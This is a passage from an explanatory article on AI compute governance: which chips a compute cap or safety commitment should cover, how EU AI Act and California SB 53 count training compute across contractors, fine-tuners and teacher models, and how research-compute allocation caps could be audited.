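# Which computers should an AI compute limit or safety commitment cover?

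## What is a compute cap, and whose compute can it cover?

A compute cap is a limit on how much computing power may go into developing artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for this computing power, which specialised chips provide when a company trains an AI model, runs experiments, or operates the finished model for its users. Caps have been proposed for laws, treaties, and pledges that AI companies could make on their own. Supporters mostly want to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and regulation can catch up. A cap is stricter than a compute threshold, above which companies take on duties such as testing or reporting but may still use more compute.

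Compute appeals to rule-makers because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large AI projects need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, which makes these projects detectable. Owners can deny users access to their machines, computing power is easy to quantify, and a few firms dominate key steps in AI chip production. Access to data, algorithms and trained models is much harder to restrict, because anyone who gets a copy can make another.

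Deciding which chips count as a developer's is harder than counting them. A developer may rent most of its machines, hand some work to contractors, let a cloud company sell one of its models, and publish another for anyone to download. A cap on "the developer's compute" could then mean several different amounts, and in the example below the largest is five times the smallest. Safety commitments, which bind a developer to certain conduct, raise the same problem. A company that promises to wait before using a new model for research has to say which computers the promise covers.

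### How to measure compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks perform in the trillions. Total FLOP measures the size of a finished job, such as a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, suit rental bills and a developer's own logs.

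Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes the method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it relies on speeds from specification sheets. Epoch AI also cautions that different chips have different strengths, so two fleets with the same rating will not necessarily train a model equally fast.

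A short formula connects the measures. If *N* chips with peak speed *s* run for a time *t* at a fraction *u* of their peak, the total compute is

$$C = N \times s \times t \times u$$

An H100 chip can perform at most 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours. At full speed they would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of their peak (an assumption for illustration), the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

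A limit on total FLOP doesn't restrict how many chips a developer uses, and a limit on the number of chips doesn't restrict how long they run. For example, if a rule forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 H100s would take about four years to reach that limit and 100,000 would take about two weeks, assuming the same performance per chip.

### Training, experiments and inference

Training is when a model learns from data. Experiments are the many smaller runs researchers use to test ideas about data, algorithms and model design. Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer, a program or an image. External inference is inference the developer runs to serve customers. Capabilities research covers the experiments, data generation and training meant to make models more capable.

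AI developers use much of their compute for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. Epoch's earlier work on 2024 found that most of the R&D compute went to research and experiments, and a smaller share to final training runs. Anthropic leans further towards R&D. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that, about two-thirds, went on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers.

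These proportions can shift quickly, because the chips are largely interchangeable. In the same filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A chip can run a model for a paying customer and, an hour later, run the same model to write training code for the developer. Inference is therefore the hardest category to write rules for, because the operation looks the same whether its output goes to a customer or is used to build the next model.

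### Four kinds of promise

A cap on one training run forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, discusses a conditional version, in which all runs above a certain size stop until the developer has put safeguards in place. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) thinks that delaying runs is not enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and the accumulated progress could take effect in a burst once runs resumed. A cap also has to define what counts as part of a run. Epoch AI notes that pre-training (the long first stage, on huge amounts of data) took 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on later stages of training, synthetic data and distillation (training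 one model on the outputs of another).

A cap on chips held limits the size of the fleet, measured in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s. Inspectors could in principle count the chips on site, and the international registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss would help. The cap would restrict serving customers and safety work along with capabilities research. It would also conflict with contracts that developers have already signed. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that sum is non-cancelable or due regardless of usage, according to a confidential prospectus reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A low enough cap would leave the company paying for machines it could not use.

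An allocation cap avoids that problem by limiting the share of compute that may go to making models more capable. The developer keeps its chips but uses more of them for customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a cap of 15%. For a hypothetical company that spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities work, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. To enforce such a cap, someone must sort every workload into the right category. Anthropic has made a related calculation, finding that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

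A commitment about conduct need not mention an amount of compute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company he runs. One step is to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that Anthropic alone draws the line between safety and capabilities work, and that nobody is watching. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a much longer wait, under which companies could automate their research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

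Lifland observes that the way to get around almost any of these regimes is to do what it forbids on compute that nobody effectively monitors. This applies to a 14-day wait as well as to a FLOP limit. If the wait covers only Anthropic's own clusters, a contractor with access to the new model could start on day one.

### How leading developers get their compute

The companies that use AI compute are often not the ones that own it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are part of larger companies, which allocate some of their compute to them. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are as follows.

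| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | A share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave joined in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly a share of Meta's fleet |
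| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | A share of its parent company's fleet |

These figures have wide ranges. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million, largely because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI is not sure that the labs at Google and Meta use even half of what their parent companies own. The division can also change. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

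A customer who rents compute pays for remote access to chips and never has physical control of them, as Mondaq's *GPUaaS* explains. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its Claude models while also competing with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

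In May 2026 Anthropic even agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX, the parent of a direct competitor. By October a series of agreements had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, for Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, according to Fortune's account of the prospectus as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The prospectus also describes a newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land and power and run the data centre day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The landowner, the operator, the lessor and Anthropic will give different answers when asked who "has" those chips.

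One useful category is controlled compute, meaning compute whose workloads the developer can start, stop and log, whether it owns or rents the chips. Anthropic's rented fleet qualifies because the company built its own coordination layer, which distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. This control has limits, because a provider can still withdraw access. Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if third parties curtail, reprice or terminate its access.

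Third-party compute is compute that someone else runs and that the developer can influence only by contract. It includes a contractor's cluster and the machines a cloud company uses to run the developer's model for its own customers. Epoch observes that the developer may lack operational control over the cloud company's machines and so be unable to switch them to research. On Epoch's high estimate, the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet.

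Compute is unreachable when the developer has neither technical nor contractual power over it. The clearest case is compute that other people use to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") the developer publishes for anyone to download. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot switch the model off and probably does not know it is running. Some compute is also unreachable for governments, such as a hidden data centre or one in a country that has not signed the agreement.

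### Four tests of coverage

Developer D, an invented company, owns 200,000 H100-equivalents and rents another 500,000, and it runs all 700,000 itself. Contractors use 100,000 on its behalf to generate and grade training data with D's models. A cloud partner uses 150,000 to serve D's model to the partner's own customers; the partner pays for those chips and keeps the revenue. Users unaffiliated with D run its open-weight model on another 50,000. The total is one million H100-equivalents, and for simplicity we assume that all of them are training or running D's models.

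How much of this compute counts as D's depends on whether we go by who owns the chips, who controls the workload, who the work is done for, or where D's models run.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Class | Ownership test | Control test | On-behalf test | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's own chips | 200,000 | Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips D rents | 500,000 | Controlled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
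| Contractors' chips | 100,000 | Third-party | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner's chips | 150,000 | Third-party | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strangers' chips | 50,000 | Unreachable | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Covered** | | | **200,000** | **700,000** | **800,000** | **1,000,000** |

An ownership test is easy to apply because chips are physical goods with invoices, and a regulator can establish who bought them without learning what they compute. But it is a poor measure of what a developer is doing. A cap of 250,000 owned chips would not restrict D, even though D directs nearly three times that number, and the test would count very little of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. A ban on buying chips is weak for the same reason if companies can still rent them, as Chinese companies apparently could under US chip rules, according to the law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026). The test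 can also count too much. Meta has started selling spare capacity to outside customers, as Hoffman's *Meta money grab is a plea to investors* (2026) describes, and an ownership test would count those customers' use against Meta. If the rule treats a long lease as ownership, D could also change its total by rewording a contract.

Owning computers is a better reason to give a compute provider legal duties than to count its whole fleet as its own research. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations of their own. Providers are suited to such duties because they can keep records of who rented what and can cut a customer off.

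The control test raises the count to 700,000, and D's responsibility then matches its power to comply. D can log every job on those chips, show the logs to an auditor and stop any job that breaks the rule. The test rests on a principle that most people find hard to reject, that nobody can answer for what they cannot control. If D had to promise that a contractor's cluster would stay within a limit, it would be vouching for machines it cannot inspect. The test also suits an allocation cap fairly well, because compute that D cannot redirect to research matters less for a rule about research.

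Under the control test, a developer can lower its total by moving work to a contractor. Suppose D ends its lease on 100,000 chips and a contractor takes the lease over, doing the same work for D as before. D's total falls from 700,000 to 600,000, but the research continues. On the earlier assumption of 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run about every two weeks.

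The on-behalf test closes that gap by counting work that others do for D, which brings the total to 800,000. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly recommends counting all of a project's compute upstream of the final system. The principle about control has less force here than it first seems, because although D does not run the contractor's machines, it decides whether to place the order and can make logs and inspections a condition of payment. A company that commissions work also knows, or can insist on knowing, roughly what the work involves.

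The test needs a workable idea of "for", and commercial contracts blur it. Contractors serve several clients at once, and a supplier may build a dataset first and look for buyers afterwards. Cloud partnerships are even harder to classify. Epoch found that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves Claude to its customers, Anthropic pays for the compute, books all the revenue and passes a share back. When Microsoft served OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not pay for the compute. It received 20% of the revenue until a renegotiation in April 2026 and has received none since. Developer D's partnership follows the current OpenAI pattern. If D had signed a contract like Anthropic's, one could fairly count the partner's 150,000 chips as used on D's behalf, and the total would be 950,000. Epoch thinks its decision to follow each company's accounting may shift its estimates by 10–25%.

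Under the model test, D is responsible for all one million. The argument for this test is that some risks are the same wherever the model runs. A model that can help design a weapon is as dangerous on a stranger's server as on D's, and one that can do AI research can do it anywhere. Lifland notes that to verify a ban on using a new model inside the company, an auditor would also have to check that copies deployed outside were not doing AI research and sending the results back.

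The principle about control matters most here. D can neither stop nor count the strangers running its model, so a developer in its position would not know the example's figure of 50,000. A hard cap on this basis could put D in breach because its free model suddenly became popular. It would also count some chips twice, since a cloud partner that builds its own models would have to report the same 150,000 under the ownership test. But D had full control over its decisions to publish the weights and to license its model to the partner, so a rule can attach conditions to those decisions without treating D as the operator of the machines that later run the model.

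Whether a wider test is stricter depends on the type of cap. If the limit is a fixed number of chips, every chip added to D's total leaves it less room. An allocation cap has the opposite effect, because D's allowance is a percentage of its total. At 15%, D could devote 30,000 H100-equivalents to capabilities research under the ownership test, 105,000 under the control test, 120,000 under the on-behalf test and 150,000 under the model test. Counting the strangers' 50,000 chips would by itself allow D another 7,500 for its own research.

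## Does work done on other people's machines count towards a model's training compute?

The four tests above sort chips at a single moment. A threshold on training compute instead applies to the total number of operations that went into one model, perhaps over many months and on several companies' machines. The EU calls this total cumulative training compute. Several laws now depend on such a total, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both set thresholds rather than caps, but a cap on training runs would require the same calculation.

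Under the EU rules, work on other people's machines generally counts if the developer commissioned the work or trained on its private results. California's law is less clear. Neither law requires a developer to count the compute that went into a "teacher", an existing model whose outputs help to train a new one. In the example below, counting it would multiply the total by five.

### The EU's 10^25 threshold

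Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be among the most capable, and to pose "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the presumption. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An amending regulation had entered into force six days earlier. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

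The EU AI Act gives little detail on how to calculate training compute. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes compute used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission gives the details in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

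Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, regardless of who owns the chips. Any development after the start of the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, whether the provider does the work or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. A company that has another company build a model for it and then markets that model is the provider. These rules in effect apply the on-behalf test to operations instead of chips.

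A separate rule covers synthetic data, meaning training material generated by an AI model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The rule has no exception for data that a supplier generated on its own cluster.

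A count of training compute that leaves out data generation could miss nearly all of the compute used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives figures for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating the data.

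The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public material. That is a good reason to ignore machine-written text that a developer happens to collect from the web, but not a dataset that the developer generated and published itself. As worded, the exclusion covers both. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, on data that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate. If the developer keeps the data private, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If it publishes the data, the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below. Competitors could then use the data too, which gives the developer a reason not to publish it.

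The Commission also excludes safety testing, exploratory research that only informs the staff, failed data experiments, and the training of helper models, such as those that score another model's answers. When a provider trains a new model to imitate an existing one (distillation), it counts the compute used to generate the imitation data but not the compute that trained the existing model. By contrast, a provider that merges existing models or starts from their weights must count all the compute behind them, so starting from the weights of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model adds the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the new model's total.

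Providers may estimate the total from chip records, using the formula given earlier, or from the design of the model. For many language models the approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission accepts an error of 30% of the reported figure. A provider could thus report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25.

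### When another firm modifies the model

Companies often take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. The European Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier if it is independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf. It can be difficult to tell whether a company fits this definition when it fine-tunes a model remotely, on the provider's machines, without holding the weights. In that case, control of the weights is an important factor and matters more than the location of the machines.

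Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to create risks that the original provider could not foresee. It chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because training a large model on the same extra data takes more compute than training a small one. The new provider's paperwork covers only the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the new provider takes on all the risk duties.

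The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and for the largest models that threshold leaves room for large modifications. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25. A firm could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model and stay below the threshold, even though that is six times the compute at which a new model is presumed risky.

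A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, since developers often keep the figure secret. If it also cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The second number is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose model. For the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, the allowance is 20 times smaller than if the modifier knew the original figure, so the developer's secrecy makes the rule stricter for its customers.

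The rule is weak when several firms modify a model in turn. For example, suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold. Three unrelated firms, A, B and C, then each add 30% of that amount and pass the modified model on.

| Firm | Compute added (FLOP) | Model's total afterwards (FLOP) | Addition as share of base model | Addition as share of model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
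| A | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 30% | 23% |
| C | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | 30% | 19% |

A firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the base model's compute, which is 2 × 10^24 here, and no firm does. But the final model has used 90% more compute than the base and has passed 10^25. A single firm doing all of this work would have become a provider before it was halfway through. Because the work is split between firms, apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. Data generation would widen this gap, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

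The answer can change if each firm adds 30% of the total compute used so far. The additions then grow from 1.8 × 10^24 to 2.34 × 10^24 and about 3.04 × 10^24. If "the original model" means the version each firm received, every addition is 30% of the original's compute, which is below a third, so the rule doesn't apply. If it means the first model in the chain, the additions by B and C both exceed a third of its compute, so both firms become providers. It is unclear from the guidelines which reading is right.

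The base model's compute is below 10^25, so a firm that doesn't know that figure and cannot estimate it must use the limit of 3.3 × 10^22. Each of the three additions is more than 50 times that limit. All three firms would therefore be providers if they lacked this information, but would have no obligations for the same changes if they had it.

The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and each case must be assessed individually. If the base model's developer had arranged for A, B and C to do the work on its behalf, all of it would count as the developer's own. For unrelated firms, a simple fix would be to count all the compute added since the base model. B would then be over the one-third threshold, at 60%, but it would need to know what A had done.

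### California's 10^26 threshold

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the law didn't count integer operations, a developer could lower its total by changing the number format its chips use. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill, so which models the law covers now depends on how it defines compute.

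The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore can't stay under 10^26 by stopping the main run early and calling the rest of the training something else. The definition contains nothing about synthetic data, teacher models or merged weights. The word "include" leaves room for a broader count, which a cautious developer might make, but the statute doesn't clearly require one.

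A separate definition covers the company. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. Rented chips fit this wording easily, but a contractor's cluster fits less well because the definition has no equivalent of the EU's phrase about work on the provider's behalf. A court might still accept the argument that a company uses the compute it pays a contractor to run.

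The definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" can give different results. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^24 to fine-tune it. On a literal reading, the modified model is a frontier model because its total includes the original run. But the firm itself has used only 10^24 operations, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer.

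SB 53 has no one-third rule. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed compute threshold for modifications (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Under a fixed threshold, the allowance would not grow with the base model, but each firm in a chain could still stay below it, just as A, B and C each stay below a third.

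Under SB 53, a frontier developer becomes a "large" one, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. No similar clause combines their compute. If one subsidiary uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and its sister company uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for it, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much by itself. The drafters could have avoided this ambiguity by repeating the words "together with its affiliates" in the compute definition.

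### One student model, three totals

A distilled model's training compute depends heavily on which computation is counted. Suppose a student model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating its training data with a teacher model takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
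| Student's training and data generation | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All of this and the teacher's training | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU guidelines, the student's training compute is 5 × 10^25 if the data is private and 3 × 10^25 if it is public, both of which are above the EU threshold. The most natural reading of SB 53 gives 3 × 10^25, and the student stays below that law's 10^26 threshold even if data generation is included. The teacher is a frontier model under SB 53, so if one company trained both models, it already has duties as a frontier developer. The law also requires a separate transparency report for each new frontier model, but the company would not have to publish one for the student. If a different company trained the student, doing so would not create any duties for that company under SB 53.

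Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue for the widest count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model, although V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches of development. Casper and his co-authors think such a standard would encourage developers to move work into whatever the rules don't count.

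They propose seven principles. A developer should count everything it spends on a project, including teachers, discarded versions, purchases and work by partners. It may exclude open resources that others provide free, and activities that only reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates if it sets them out in an itemised report that auditors can check. Cost and compute should trigger duties separately, and regulators should update the rules regularly. Several companies in a formal partnership count as one developer, which would cover the two Californian subsidiaries.

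Another of their provisions would close the loophole for data that developers publish themselves. If a developer openly released a resource shortly before the project began, for example within six months, regulators may require the developer to count it. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, then download it and continue training without counting the compute already used to train it.

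Even under these principles, the student's total depends on where the teacher came from. If the developer trained the teacher as part of the project, the total is 2.5 × 10^26. If the teacher was someone else's open-weight model, the total is 5 × 10^25, because the teacher's training is exempt and only the data generation is added. If the developer paid to query a closed model, it would have to estimate the compute behind those queries, and it is unclear whether it should also count a share of the teacher's training. The principles measure what a developer put into its project. That is a fair basis for assigning duties but a less reliable guide to what the model can do, since the student would be equally capable in every case.

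### Getting more capability from less training

Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that weaken the link between training compute and capability. They wrote before SB 53 and the EU guidelines, when the main American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. The later rules dealt with some of their concerns.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment in the EU guidelines | Treatment in SB 53 |
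|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About a 2% gain in performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Counted for the provider; one-third rule for other firms | Counted if the developer applies it |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Saves up to about 10 times the compute | Private data generation counted, teacher's training not | Not mentioned |
| Model expansion | Saves 20–76% | Compute behind the starting weights counted | Probably counted as a modification |
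| Heavier inference | Can save about 99% of training compute | Not counted | Not counted |

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the US count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Firms A, B and C would all exceed that threshold, which is less than half the EU's threshold of one-third. The two are only loosely comparable, because the 15% threshold determines whether fine-tuning compute counts at all, while the EU's determines who becomes responsible for the model.

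Model reuse covers distillation and similar methods that use a trained model to help train a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. A regulator that did so would treat the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the student above as equivalent to as much as 3 × 10^26. Unlike adding up the whole chain, this method has the advantage of needing no records from the teacher's developer. But tenfold is an upper estimate, so applying it to every student would overstate the equivalent compute for many of them. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure compute savings.

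Model expansion means enlarging a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. If it saves 20–76% of the compute, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the compute used to produce the starting weights, as the EU guidelines do, includes the first stage of training that would otherwise be missed, but it doesn't correct for any saving that remains once every operation is counted.

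Heavier inference is the hardest case to deal with because the extra compute is used after training. A model can produce better answers if it uses more compute on each one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that training compute can be cut by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 if inference compute is increased by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Using this much compute on every query is expensive, which limits how widely the method can be used. Still, a model far below a training threshold could match one above it on selected tasks, and the extra compute might run entirely on machines rented by a customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training-compute regimes and finds that none imposes any duty related to inference.

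### Objections to counting everything upstream

Developers may not have the figures they need to count work done on other people's machines. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model to give answers that people prefer. A pool of outside models and an earlier version of Tülu answered a set of prompts, another capable model graded the answers, and only some of the answers were used in training. The developer can count its own operations, but for a closed outside model it can see the bill and not the number of parameters or the hardware. Even open models can be hard to assess. *GPAI Consultation*, the reply of the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe to the Commission's consultation, found in a sample that parameter counts were usually easy to obtain but the number of training tokens was harder to determine.

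Casper and his co-authors partly address this problem with a separate cost threshold, since an invoice is easy to audit even when the compute behind it is unknown. A company that buys synthetic data can also require the seller to provide compute records. Neither remedy helps with free public data, which may be why both the Commission and Casper's group exempt most of it.

Fuller counts also take more work to prepare and check. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model or creates training inputs tailored to the model's current state, but not computation used to create datasets that other projects could reuse. If the student's teacher wrote ordinary text, the total would be 3 × 10^25. If it supplied "soft labels" (its probabilities for each possible answer), the computation behind them would count as well. Developers could also skip detailed tracking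 of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total.

This saves work, but it treats private synthetic text more leniently than the Commission does, and a developer could choose its method of distillation to suit the rule. Counting more items also doesn't necessarily make the total more reliable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the EU, US and UK rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check whether distillation, fine-tuning or training split between several parties has kept a model under a threshold.

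Adding a teacher model's training compute to each student's total can also count the same compute several times. Suppose ten developers each distil the same teacher, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and each uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for data generation and training. If each developer includes the teacher's training, their reports sum to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, although only 7 × 10^26 was actually used. Dividing the teacher's training compute equally among the ten would correct the sum and give each student 7 × 10^25, below 10^26. But a company could then lower every student's count by training more students from the same teacher, and no count would be final until the last student was finished.

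Double counting is a serious error in a limit on the total compute of a company or country. It matters much less for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because a teacher model passes on its abilities to the tenth student as well as to the first. A better objection to adding up compute for such a threshold is that the sum may exaggerate what a model has gained. Erben and colleagues give the example of merging two separately trained models, which adds their compute together without a proportional increase in capabilities. Two models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would cross the EU threshold when merged, even if the result was barely better than either.

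These objections justify leaving out a teacher model's training compute when the teacher belongs to somebody else and its training records are unavailable. They are much weaker when a developer distils its own earlier model, because the developer has the records and no outside supplier has to reveal anything. The EU guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute in this case too.

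## How would a cap on research compute treat work done outside the company?

Under a 15% allocation cap, Developer D could use 105,000 of the 700,000 H100-equivalents it controls for capabilities research. Because the cap is a fraction, the rule has to define both research compute and total compute. D could do more research than the cap appears to allow if the rule leaves work on a contractor's chips out of research compute, or if it includes chips that only serve a cloud partner's customers in total compute.

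AI Futures Project published two designs in 2026. Its August design sets minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for openly published safety work. The November design caps capabilities research directly and relies on regular audited reports, which the group calls Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD).

### From workload logs to an audited report

As a first step, Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets, plus pointers to any jobs or AI agents the job started and to the agent, if any, that started it. An auditor can use these pointers to trace a chain of automated work back to its origin. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript only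 if it is allowed to keep it.

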